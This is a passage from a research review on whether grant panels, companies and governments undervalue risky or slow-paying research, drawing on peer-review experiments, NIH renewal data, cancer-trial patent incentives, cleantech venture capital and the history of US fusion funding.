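| As above, adjusted for the original score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| As above, comparing each reviewer with himself or herself | −0.91 | +0.51 |

The changes are in points on a scale of 1 to 8 or 1 to 9, relative to reviewers who saw scores in line with their own. In the comparison of all reviews, some of the difference between criticism and praise may come from where reviewers started, because in the first competition those who had given very high scores could see only lower ones, and those who had given very low scores could see only higher ones. Reviews with middling original scores avoid this problem, because the researchers could show those reviewers either higher or lower scores. In the simplest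 comparison of those reviews, the gap between criticism and praise nearly disappears. It widens again when the researchers adjust for the original score, and further when they compare each reviewer's own reviews with each other, though this last comparison uses fewer reviews (305 instead of 430) and is much less precise. Reviewers clearly respond to each other's scores, but it is less certain that criticism affects them more than praise does.

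In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. When reviewers had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments were about the proposal itself, such as its methods or likely impact, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Many reviewers who saw lower scores appear to have looked again for faults they had missed. Those who saw higher or similar scores were more likely to write that they trusted their first judgement.

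The revisions could change who won. Lane and colleagues examined 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Reviewers had lowered their scores in 25% of these reviews and raised them in 9%. Based on these revisions, four of the original top ten in the first competition would have lost their prizes, and two of the original top five in the second would have lost their grants.

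Lane and colleagues call this a conservative effect because it favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. It would hurt ambitious proposals more than others only if they have more weaknesses or attract more criticism. That is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how risky the proposals were.

### Whether to fund the projects that divide reviewers

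NIH ranks projects by their average score, which ignores how much the reviewers disagreed. A project whose scores are split evenly between 4s and 6s averages 5, and so does one split evenly between 3s and 7s. Critics of averaging argue that a bold idea is more likely to divide opinion, so a funder that looks only at the average will miss projects with passionate supporters.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank projects in the order they would fund them. The researchers saw four projects at a time, each with a real title and abstract and 30 invented review scores.

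They cared most about the average score but also liked disagreement. Other things equal, they would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In the example above, the variance rises from 1 to 4, so they would give up about 0.3 points to fund the more divisive project. This preference is fairly mild, since a one-standard-deviation increase in variance raised a project's chance of being chosen by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 18 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the average score.

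A very low score hurt a project about as much as a very high one helped it. This seems to contradict the finding of Lane and colleagues, but the two groups had different tasks. The reviewers in the medical school competitions had already judged a proposal and were deciding whether they had missed something. The scientists in the choice experiment saw only the finished scores, with no criticisms to follow up. People may be more sensitive to faults when they are reviewing than when they choose between projects that others have reviewed.

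The choice experiment also complicates the finding that specialists are harsh. Scientists more strongly preferred projects that experts disagreed about when the projects were close to their own research. Specialists may find more faults in a proposal and still be more willing to back one their colleagues disagree about.

Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to several sets of review scores to estimate how funding decisions would change when money is tight. On average, the change would reverse about 5% of decisions, or 10% using the preferences of scientists close to the subject. It is less clear that it would help novel research, because reviewers in the hormone-disease competition disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. Reviewers did disagree more about the risky proposals in the mock reviews, so a rule that rewards disagreement might help risky projects more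 than novel ones.

Scientists were also less willing to fund divisive projects when money was short. A separate group of 250 scientists chose four projects out of ten. When told that the budget now covered only three, they tended to drop a project with widely spread scores, but they showed no similar tendency to add such a project when the budget grew to cover five. All of these choices were hypothetical, and a scientist who had to defend a failed project to an agency might choose more cautiously.

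### How a panel reaches a cautious decision

For *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (2025), Oxley, who works at the Research Council of Norway, observed 75 grant review panels and interviewed 82 panellists over three years. The panels served eight funding competitions at five organisations, at national, Nordic and European level.

According to Oxley, panellists are cautious even before they meet. They tend to focus more on a proposal's faults than its potential, and they prefer sure outcomes to uncertain ones. Discussion then strengthens these tendencies through what psychologists call group polarisation, in which people who lean one way often lean further after talking to others who share their view.

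The funder's rules can make it worse. Some scoring instructions describe a top proposal as one without faults, which encourages panellists to look for faults even in proposals with exceptional promise. Low success rates have a similar effect, because panellists who can fund only a few applications start to see their job as finding reasons to reject the rest.

A hypothetical panel can fund one proposal in ten. One applicant has a brilliant idea but has not explained how she will recruit enough patients. Another has a decent idea and a complete plan. The panel members quickly agree that the recruitment problem is real, but not on how much the brilliant idea might be worth. They favor the complete plan, even though none of them set out to avoid ambitious research.

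Oxley's explanation differs from the early-results argument, which starts with a funder's need to justify its spending. Oxley's panels can become cautious without pressure from a legislature, because faults are easier to agree on than potential. The experiments fit parts of this explanation, since reviewers in the medical school competitions searched for faults after seeing criticism, and the scientists in the choice experiment gave up divisive projects when their budget fell. But observing the panels cannot by itself show how they would have decided with different instructions or more money.

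*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) describes an experiment that changes the instructions given to one of the four reviewers on each of 133 proposals. Three reviewers use the funder's standard form, which asks for scores on four criteria and an overall grade. The fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes, gives each one a value from 0 to 10 and a probability, and then fills in the same form. The researchers use the listed values and probabilities to calculate the project's expected value. A project with a 10% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 90% chance of one worth 1 would score 1.9, ahead of a project certain to produce an outcome worth 1.5.

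The researchers plan to compare which proposals would win under each method. If risky proposals do better when reviewers estimate value and probability separately, that would suggest the standard form encourages caution. The trial's registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

The design has some weaknesses. The last reviewer to join gets the new form, and people who join late may differ from those who join early. A ranking based on one reviewer per proposal will be less reliable than one based on three. Values stop at 10, so a reviewer who thinks one outcome is a thousand times better than another has no practical way to record that.

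### Waiting times and intermediate results

These experiments do not test how reviewers treat a project that will take decades or show few signs of progress along the way, which is the question fusion power raises. The experimenters varied the risks, the scores of other reviewers or the choice of reviewer, and measured novelty, but they did not vary how long a project would take or how visible its intermediate results would be.

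The follow-up grants in the hormone-disease competition were meant to help scientists produce preliminary data for later NIH applications, so applicants did not need such data to compete. The most novel proposals still scored badly after statistical adjustments. If novelty did lower their scores, a demand for preliminary data cannot be the only reason.

Journals, whose reviewers judge research after the results are in, seem to favor novelty. The University of Michigan School of Information reports a study by Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers behind the two medical school experiments, and his colleagues. It found that journals were more likely to accept novel manuscripts than less novel ones, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic about both. Teplitskiy suggests that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage earlier on, when it is much less certain that they will work. Seeing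 results may reduce reviewers' distrust of novelty, which would help explain the contrast with grant proposals. But the contrast could also arise because novel projects that fail may never become manuscripts, and because journals have their own reasons to want surprising papers.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by sending different reviewers the same proposal, changing only the expected completion date or adding a halfway experiment to show whether the project was likely to succeed. Comparing the scores would show how much reviewers dislike waiting and how much they value an intermediate result. To find out whether reviewers overvalue that result, the researchers would also have to state what each version would be worth if it succeeded.

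Even then, scores cannot show whether the reviewers were right. None of these experiments tracked what became of the rejected proposals, and many rejected ideas leave little to track. According to older figures that Boudreau and colleagues cite, between 33% and 48% of natural scientists whose application is initially rejected stop working on that line of research. Low scores may be accurate if the most novel proposals usually lead nowhere, but they may be serious mistakes if a few of those proposals would have led to major discoveries. Funded projects leave more evidence. When scientists apply to NIH to renew a grant, researchers can compare the panel's decision with what the project has already produced.

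## What grant, drug-trial and venture records show

### Grant renewals at the NIH

Scientists who hold an R01, the NIH's standard research grant, can apply to renew it when it ends. By then the grant has usually produced papers, each of which must acknowledge it. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, used these papers to measure how much risk scientists took in 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015. They then checked which grants the NIH renewed (45.2% of them).

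No single measure captures scientific risk, so they used four:

| Measure | A grant scores high if | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most and least cited papers are far apart in citations | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | later papers cite its most disruptive paper but not the work that paper built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | its papers combine topics that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
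| Standing out | its papers combine topics that appear in no other grant from the same institute and panel that year | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

The figures are percentage-point differences in renewal rate from grants in the middle of the range. Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants that went to the same panel and institute. They adjusted for the year, the grant's length, the scientist's age, sex, degree, citations and earlier funding, and the institution's total NIH funding.

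On all four measures, more of the gap comes from a bonus for the safest grants than from a penalty for the riskiest, so panels seem mainly to favor steady work. Grants with the most disruptive papers even did somewhat better than those with the next most disruptive.

Panels were more likely to renew grants whose papers combined topics in ways new to the medical literature, and this effect was about as large as the penalty for risk. But very novel proposals scored badly in the hormone-disease competition. The difference may arise because renewal panels, like journal reviewers, see novel work after it has produced papers.

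This does not fit well with the early-results argument, in which the problem is a lack of intermediate results, because a renewal panel has plenty of them. Risky grants seem to fare worse because their results are uneven. A panel that counts a failed project against a scientist who also had a success is punishing failure in the way that discourages exploration in Manso's model.

Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think the penalty is too large. First, a funder should tolerate more risk with new scientists and novel fields, because it knows least about them and has the most to learn. But new and early-career scientists faced a larger penalty on most of the measures. In more novel research, the penalty was clearly larger only for pivoting and standing out. Second, among renewed grants, papers from the riskier ones were cited more often by patents, which suggests that risky grants had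 to meet a higher standard for renewal. For extreme outcomes, this pattern reversed after they adjusted for the grant's earlier productivity. The patent comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it uses averages. If risky grants vary more in value, the renewed ones will be better on average even when every grant has to meet the same standard.

Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only grants that had already won funding once and had produced at least one paper, so their sample excludes rejected first applications and complete failures. When a grant was not renewed, they could not tell whether the panel had turned the scientist down or the scientist had never reapplied. They also inferred the risk of the next stage from the results of the last one. They expect the penalty to be larger among all applications, but they present their results as correlations. Adjusting for the number and quality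 of the papers generally makes the penalty smaller, but it is hard to know whether to adjust, since good papers may result from a good scientist or from the risk itself.

### Longer and more forgiving grants

The best-known evidence on patient funding comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record matched that of the investigators. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people instead of projects. During the study period, it appointed investigators for five years, was lenient at the first review, and tapered off the money if it did not renew them.

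After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. The extra flops suggest that the institute wasn't just good at spotting rising stars, who should have had more hits but not more failures.

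That answer is only partly convincing, because flops rose roughly in line with total output, and the striking change was in the hits. The institute's scientists may have taken more risks, or they may have been better than their earlier records showed. Their funding also differed from an NIH grant in ways other than length.

### Novel applicants in Europe

The European Research Council (ERC) began in 2007 with the explicit aim of funding "high-risk, high-gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, tested whether it did. According to Science|Business, which published a response from the ERC's side, they studied the years 2007 to 2013 and counted applicants as novel if their earlier papers cited unusual combinations of journals. The measure therefore describes applicants' past work, which may differ from what they proposed.

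Applicants with a record of highly novel work were less likely to win funding, even among the most cited researchers. The disadvantage was larger for early-career applicants, except those at top institutions. In their review *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2025, revised January 2026), Franzoni and Veugelers suggest that panels tolerate novelty from people and institutions they trust.

Veugelers and colleagues also asked whether winning a grant led scientists to do more novel work. It made no significant difference for senior scientists. Early-career winners later produced more highly novel work than rejected applicants did, but partly because the rejected applicants produced less of it than before, perhaps having learned that novelty was not rewarded. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates the grant's benefits, because some of the difference comes from the harm done by rejection.

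The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, gave researchers a rarer kind of data, ten years of proposals including the rejected ones. Franzoni and Veugelers report that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panel meetings, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score. Since the average funding rate was 21.4%, this reduced their chances by 7 to 9%. The result fits Oxley's account that discussion makes panels more cautious, but it suggests a much smaller penalty than the one in the hormone-disease competition.

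Franzoni and Veugelers slightly overstate the evidence when they conclude that funders consistently put such research at a disadvantage. The NIH renewals rewarded novelty, and a French programme neither favoured nor penalised applicants with a novel record. Another study they review found that the NIH prefers ideas that are 7 to 10 years old to both newer and older ones. They also cite a study of Japanese research by Jian Wang, Lee and Walsh as evidence that competitive grants discourage creative work. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, instead report that the same study found projects with competitive grants more novel on average than projects funded internally by institutions, but that this advantage held only for high-status scientists and reversed for the rest.

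Most of these studies measure novelty, so even a consistent penalty would not show that panels dislike waiting.

### Were the rejected projects any good?

Grant records rarely show whether panels are right to reject bold proposals, because the usual test compares scores with later results only for funded proposals.

Review panels do not seem to be very good at ranking the grants they fund. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) describes a set of 6,873 NIH heart, lung and blood grants in which the panel's ranking was barely better than chance at distinguishing grants that produced a highly cited paper from those that did not. In 2009 the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act briefly gave the NIH more money, and its heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 grants that would normally have missed the funding cutoff. Their citations per dollar did not differ detectably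 from those of 458 grants that had made it. If panels cannot separate projects near the cutoff, a funder could replace some safe ones with ambitious ones with little apparent loss.

It is less obvious how to pick the ambitious proposals. Some funders have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. They hope that a single enthusiastic reviewer has seen something that the average score doesn't reflect. Wang tested this idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference suited the test because it publishes its reviewers' scores and many of the papers it rejects later appear elsewhere.

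If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer would have done about as well as a lottery, with a difference of at most five percentile points in later citations. Choosing those with the highest average scores would have done 7.75 percentile points better than choosing those with one enthusiastic reviewer (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Average scores therefore helped predict citations even among papers the conference rejected.

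This is evidence against the view that averaging hides breakthroughs, although it comes from conference papers, which, unlike grant proposals, describe finished work. Wang could also verify later citations for only 69.8% of the eligible papers. Franzoni and Veugelers cite simulations in which golden tickets help novel proposals. Both findings can be true, because the simulations measure whether more novel projects get funded, while Wang measures whether the chosen work is later cited.

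### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

Cancer trials vary in how long they take, unlike the projects in these records. To win approval, a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. That takes a short trial if patients typically die within months, but a very long one if they typically live for ten years.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials published in the same journal in 2011. One tested a drug for cancer that had spread, followed patients for a median of about 13 months and took 3 years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed patients for a median of 9 years and took 18 years in all. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

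A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file before trials begin because waiting would risk losing the patent to a rival. Each extra year of testing therefore costs them a year of patent-protected sales.

The model that Budish and colleagues built makes this exact. Let δ be the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit this year, allowing for both discounting and the chance that something better replaces the drug. If the drug goes on sale *t* years after the company files, the patent covers this share of its useful life:

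$$1-\delta^{\,20-t}$$

With δ at 0.95, for illustration, the share is about 58% when *t* is 3 and about 10% when *t* is 18. If the company is also impatient and values next year's profits at only 0.90 of this year's, its protected years are worth about 35% of what the drug's useful life is worth to society when *t* is 3, and about 4% when *t* is 18. The quick drug's advantage grows from about sixfold to about tenfold.

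Society also prefers quick results, other things equal, because patients benefit sooner. A company that favours short trials is biased only if its interest in a project falls faster than society's as the trial gets longer. In the model, this happens whenever the patent term is finite and starts at invention, or whenever companies are more impatient than society.

To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records, for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not, which had a survival rate of about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Overall, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials,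 and adjusting for the number of patients made little difference.

This could still have another explanation, such as early cancers being harder to study or their patients being less desperate for new drugs. Budish and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at blood cancers. Regulators have long accepted blood counts and bone marrow tests as evidence that a leukaemia drug works. These early measures, called surrogate endpoints, stand in for survival and allow a short trial even when patients live for years.

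Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had roughly twice as many trials as other cancers. But where patients died quickly, so that a surrogate would save little time, the two groups had similar numbers. If blood cancers had more trials simply because they were easier to study, they should have had more at every survival rate. This comparison does not rule out an advantage that applied only to slow-moving blood cancers. Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting a year from the time to market raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

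They then compared public and private sponsors to see whether companies respond too strongly. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor received public money. However, the registry lists no sponsor for about half of all trials, and public agencies may be deliberately filling a gap that companies leave. Either way, companies neglect long trials more than public funders do. The state looks like the more patient funder, as EUROfusion claims, but it also sponsored fewer trials where patients survived longer.

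A raw count of company trials cannot separate the effect of a long trial from the effect of a large market. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports that companies mainly sponsor trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Patients with three of these often live a long time, which can seem to show that long trials don't deter companies, but all four cancers are also very common.

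### What the delay cost, and how surrogates help

Budish and colleagues estimated the cost by comparing survival gains across cancers. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for others, and the difference was largest where patients already lived longest. If other cancers had followed this pattern, five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about 1.07 extra years of life per patient. Across all patients newly diagnosed with cancer in the US that year, the total is about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year, with a 95% interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

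Budish and colleagues warn that this estimate measures the harm from slow trials, including trials that a perfectly patient company would also have avoided, rather than the harm from companies' bias. The estimate also assumes that other cancers could have had surrogates as good as blood counts, and nobody knows whether they could.

A bad surrogate gives the funder a clear intermediate result that means nothing. For example, a drug can lower the level of a protein linked to prostate cancer without helping anyone live longer. According to *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism*, most of the surrogates in cancer trials have not been shown to predict survival or quality of life. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* notes that checking a surrogate takes many trials, which uses up some of the time it was supposed to save. It also lists as a drawback that surrogates have probably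 led companies to test drugs on patients with less advanced disease, where the market is larger. Budish and colleagues would count that shift as a benefit if the surrogate is sound.

The shift has been limited. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that only a third of trials used overall survival as their main measure, yet two thirds were still in palliative care, where treatment aims to prolong life or relieve symptoms rather than cure the disease.

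The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, established that high blood pressure and cholesterol lead to heart disease. Companies could then use blood pressure and cholesterol as surrogates, testing whether drugs lowered them instead of waiting for heart attacks. No single company had much reason to pay for a study like Framingham, because its rivals would have benefited just as much. All six drugs that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer also relied on either surrogates or public trials. The cervical cancer vaccines, for instance, were approved because they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

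A patient funder can therefore sometimes fix a project's lack of intermediate results by paying to find a good early measure, and less patient funders will follow. As alternatives, Budish and colleagues consider subsidies for slow research and patents that start when a drug goes on sale. US law already goes a little way towards such patents by giving some drugs back half a year of patent for each year in trials, up to five years. Changing patents would not make managers more patient, though, and Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the problem comes from patents and how much from impatient managers.

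With a surrogate, a company learns sooner whether its drug works and can also start selling it sooner. Their blood cancer results cannot show which of these attracted the money. The distinction matters for fusion because a record fusion gain gives investors information but nothing to sell.

### Venture capital in clean energy

Venture investors put over $25 billion into clean energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half of it, according to Benjamin Gaddy, Varun Sivaram and colleagues in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2017). They compared these investments with ones in software and medical technology and found that clean energy combined high risk with low returns. Companies developing new materials, chemicals, processes or hardware used the most capital and had the worst results, while energy software companies did better.

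Venture funds usually have to return their investors' money in about ten years, which works against slow projects much as a patent term does. A new kind of solar cell or biofuel could spend most of that time in the laboratory. The company then needed hundreds of millions of dollars for a factory, often before it had finished developing the product. Even a successful company had thin margins, because customers buy electricity and fuel on price. In medicine, a large drug company will often buy a start-up with promising trial results. Utilities and oil companies were much less willing to buy energy start-ups whose products were promising but unproven.

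Solyndra, a Californian solar company, ran into several of these problems. Its tube-shaped panels avoided the refined silicon that ordinary panels need, which looked promising while silicon was expensive. The company built a large factory, partly paid for with a loan of $535 million guaranteed by the federal government, but by then the price of silicon had collapsed. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011.

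Investors in that boom at first funded long-term, capital-heavy projects generously, then lost money and left. That looks more like learning than a fixed preference for early results. Matthias van den Heuvel and David Popp, in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy* (2022), also doubt that slowness and capital needs were the main problem, and put more weight on weak demand and the small chance of a very large payoff. One boom is not enough to decide between these explanations, especially one that coincided with a financial crisis, cheap natural gas and a surge in Chinese solar production.

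Software provides better evidence that investors like cheap tests. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf studied how venture investing changed after cloud computing made internet businesses much cheaper to start. Investors put small sums into more young companies and abandoned more of them. These companies could show within months whether anyone wanted their product. Franzoni and Veugelers think this kind of staged funding suits only a minority of natural science, because so much of it needs expensive equipment before researchers can test anything.

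### Programme directors at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, seeks some of the benefits of staged funding without needing a quick sale. Congress modelled it on DARPA. Its programme directors are technical specialists who serve for a few years. Each director picks a problem, such as cheaper grid storage, and sets targets for cost and performance. Outside experts score the proposals and applicants can reply to the criticism, but the director does not have to follow the scores when recommending projects.

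Funding usually lasts up to about three years, and the director and research team agree on milestones at the start. The director follows the work through regular reports and visits. If a project misses an important milestone, the director can change the plan, move the remaining money to a more promising part of the work, or end the project. A director who understands why a milestone was missed can avoid the mistake in the earlier two-stage example, where a strict contract cancels a project that is still worth finishing.

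This freedom seems to change what gets funded. Wang cites Goldstein and Kearney (2024), who found that ARPA-E's directors favour proposals that divide reviewers or that reviewers call creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. That is encouraging, but short-term performance is a poor guide to projects meant to produce results much later, and nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have done.

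Officials who are free to fund risky research do not always make much use of that freedom. From 1990 to 2006 the US National Science Foundation let its programme directors fund risky projects without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers describe the programme as highly successful at producing transformative research, but its directors routinely spent only a small percentage of the money available.

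A public agency also cannot necessarily bring a company to market. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (2020), Anna Goldstein and colleagues followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. These start-ups patented more than rejected applicants and other clean energy start-ups, and did better in business than the rejected applicants. But they were not significantly more likely than other clean energy start-ups to survive, raise venture capital, be acquired, or go public.

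## Public fusion research as a test case

The US Congress has decided every year since the 1950s how much to spend on fusion, and it has usually explained its decision in writing. If funders neglect projects that pay off only at the end, fusion should have been underfunded, especially when results were slow. Its budget should have survived repeated failures if funders instead prefer projects that promise distant benefits.

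### What the United States has spent

Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, reviewed four decades of these explanations for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. He also converted the budgets for magnetic fusion into constant dollars:

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | In 2000 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 29 | 130 |
| 1973 | 40 | 144 |
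| 1975 | 105 | 317 |
| 1977 | 312 | 815 |
| 1980 | 355 | 724 |
| 1984 | 471 | 739 |
| 1988 | 335 | 464 |
| 1995 | 373 | 411 |
| 1996 | 244 | 263 |
| 2000 | 250 | 250 |
| 2025 | 790 | about 440 |
| 2026 | 806 | about 440 |

The last two budgets come from the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), and their conversion is rough and uses general US inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the government now spends a little over half what it spent in 1977.

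The boom of the 1970s had two possible causes, a scientific result and an oil crisis. According to the Institute for Progress' *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), Soviet physicists announced in 1968 that their tokamaks had held a plasma at 10 million degrees for up to 20 milliseconds. A large Princeton machine of a different design had reached only one million degrees for one millisecond. British scientists confirmed the Soviet result in 1969, and laboratories around the world began building tokamaks.

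But the US budget grew by only about 10% in real terms over the next four years. Congress raised it by another third for fiscal 1974, just before Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States. By 1977 the budget was more than four times its 1974 level. A spectacular intermediate result increased funding somewhat, and fear about energy supplies increased it much more. Still, Congress might not have chosen fusion during the oil crisis if the tokamak had not made it look promising.

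The current administration requested $744.8 million for fusion in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*. That was $45.2 million less than the 2025 budget and $61 million less than Congress then provided. At the same time, Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) reports that ARPA-E committed $135 million to fusion over 18 months, its largest fusion investment so far.

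### The 1976 plan and its chart

People who think governments starved fusion of funding often cite a chart based on the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The plan came from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran US fusion research before the Department of Energy took over. ERDA's planners described five levels of effort and estimated when each might lead to a demonstration plant, one that could serve as a model for commercial reactors.

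| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | Possibly never | No estimate |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Faster plans would cost less overall, except for the crash programme, which would cost more. Most of the money in the first three costed plans would pay for running the programme each year, so finishing sooner would save several years of salaries and experiments.

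The planners worked out the aggressive option in the most detail. Princeton's large Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor would start in 1981. A machine to test ignition, the point at which fusion keeps the plasma hot without outside heating, would follow in the mid-1980s. An experimental reactor would produce net electricity by the early 1990s, and the demonstration plant would open in 1998. Before major steps, the programme would rate its physics and engineering as good, fair or poor, then decide whether to build, wait or switch to another design. This was staged funding, with plenty of intermediate results for fusion's managers to show a funder along the way.

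At first, Congress provided slightly more than the moderate option required. With Rowberg's price adjustments, its budgets for 1978 and 1979 come to about $325 million and $322 million in 1978 dollars. But by 1988, the moderate option required $572 million and the aggressive one $879 million, while Congress provided about $190 million. Between 1978 and 1998 the programme received roughly $4.5 billion, less than a third of the cost of the aggressive option.

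The popular version of the chart adds actual spending to the plan's projections and labels the lowest projection "fusion never". ERDA had written more cautiously that at this pace a practical system "might never be built". Daily Kos' *1978 Proposal for fusion energy funding vs. actual* (2013), a post on a left-leaning political site, uses the comparison to blame conservative policies going back to the Reagan administration. That accusation fits the steep cuts of Reagan's second term better than it fits the earlier years. Real spending had already fallen by 11% between 1977 and 1980, under President Carter, and Reagan's first budget asked for more money for fusion.

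The chart is good evidence that the United States never paid for the programme its planners described, and so never tested their plan. But it cannot show that the money would have produced a power plant, because the projections came from the people who ran the programme and wanted it to grow, and they were estimating the cost of machines that nobody had built.

The copied chart leaves out the uncertainty in ERDA's projections. ERDA expected the date to depend on research results as well as funding. Under the aggressive option, disappointing results could delay a tokamak demonstration plant from 1998 to about 2005. If the results were poor enough, the programme would have to reconsider the tokamak altogether. ERDA also said it could meet the same dates with less money by skipping some tests and accepting more risk.

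Congress did fund the Princeton tokamak, so its record gives some idea of how the plan might have gone. It started in 1982, about a year late, but did not burn a deuterium-tritium mixture until 1993. Its designers wanted it to break even, but it reached a fusion gain of only about 0.3. The larger Joint European Torus, also designed to break even, fell short. Both machines were large advances on earlier ones, but their delays and shortfalls suggest that the later steps would also have had problems.

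### A law without the money

In 1979 a House committee asked DOE what it would take to open a demonstration plant by 1995 or 2000. Either schedule would cost about $12 billion in 1981 dollars, but the 1995 schedule would require more than $1 billion in some years, while annual spending on the 2000 schedule would peak at $700 million.

Congress chose the later date in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which set targets of 1990 for an engineering test machine and 2000 for a demonstration plant. The act could set goals and authorise spending, but Congress had to appropriate the money separately each year. Appropriations rose from $394 million in 1981 to $471 million in 1984, which barely kept up with inflation. They then fell, and DOE built neither the test machine nor the demonstration plant.

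Rowberg's history shows how quickly expectations changed. In 1983 Congress noted that practical fusion power was still very far off, and in 1984 House appropriators worried that DOE was now talking about a timeline of 40 to 50 years. They told the department to establish the science before the engineering. Senate appropriators wanted DOE to prove the basic idea on the Princeton tokamak before committing to an ignition machine.

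The Act is weak evidence of a preference for long-horizon research. An ambitious goal was enough to win a vote, but Congress did not provide the money it required. Legislators could take credit for the goal in 1980 and leave later Congresses to fund it.

### The machines that lost their money

Fusion research produces intermediate results, but each one tends to cost much more than the last. Rowberg cites estimates from 1999 that a first test of a concept would cost less than $10 million and a proof of principle up to $100 million. A machine to improve performance would cost up to $500 million, and one to develop fusion as an energy source up to $3 billion. A good result therefore leads to a request for several times as much money, often just when the funder hopes for a return.

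A magnetic mirror holds plasma in a straight tube, with stronger magnetic fields at the ends to reflect escaping particles. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory spent nine years and $372 million building the largest one ever made, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility. DOE mothballed it the day after it was completed in 1986 and cancelled it the next year. Officials said they needed to save money.

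By then, however, a smaller machine built to test the same design had run into serious problems, giving DOE good reason to doubt that the large one would work as planned. The department had started building both machines in the same year, and it kept paying for the large one despite this warning. This was like paying for the second stage in the earlier two-stage example before seeing the test result.

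The Compact Ignition Tokamak, which was meant to be the ignition machine in the 1976 plan, was never built. Congress paid for preliminary work but refused any construction money for 1989 because of budget pressure, and DOE dropped the project in the early 1990s. A later Princeton machine, the Tokamak Physics Experiment, was meant to complement ITER, the international tokamak. In 1993, Senate appropriators worried that the investment would be wasted unless other countries committed to building ITER, and the project ended after the 1995 budget cut.

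That cut reduced the 1996 budget to $244 million, about a third less than both the previous year's budget and DOE's request. (Rowberg describes a 40% cut in his text, but his table shows a third.) Commercial Fusion's *Recalling a prediction of the 1996 U.S. fusion restructuring plan* attributes the cut partly to the new Republican majority's promise to balance the federal budget. Congress told DOE to shift the programme's focus from building a reactor to plasma science and alternatives to the tokamak. The programme changed its name from Magnetic Fusion Energy to Fusion Energy Sciences and later moved into the department's science budget. By 2000 it no longer had a target date for commercial power.

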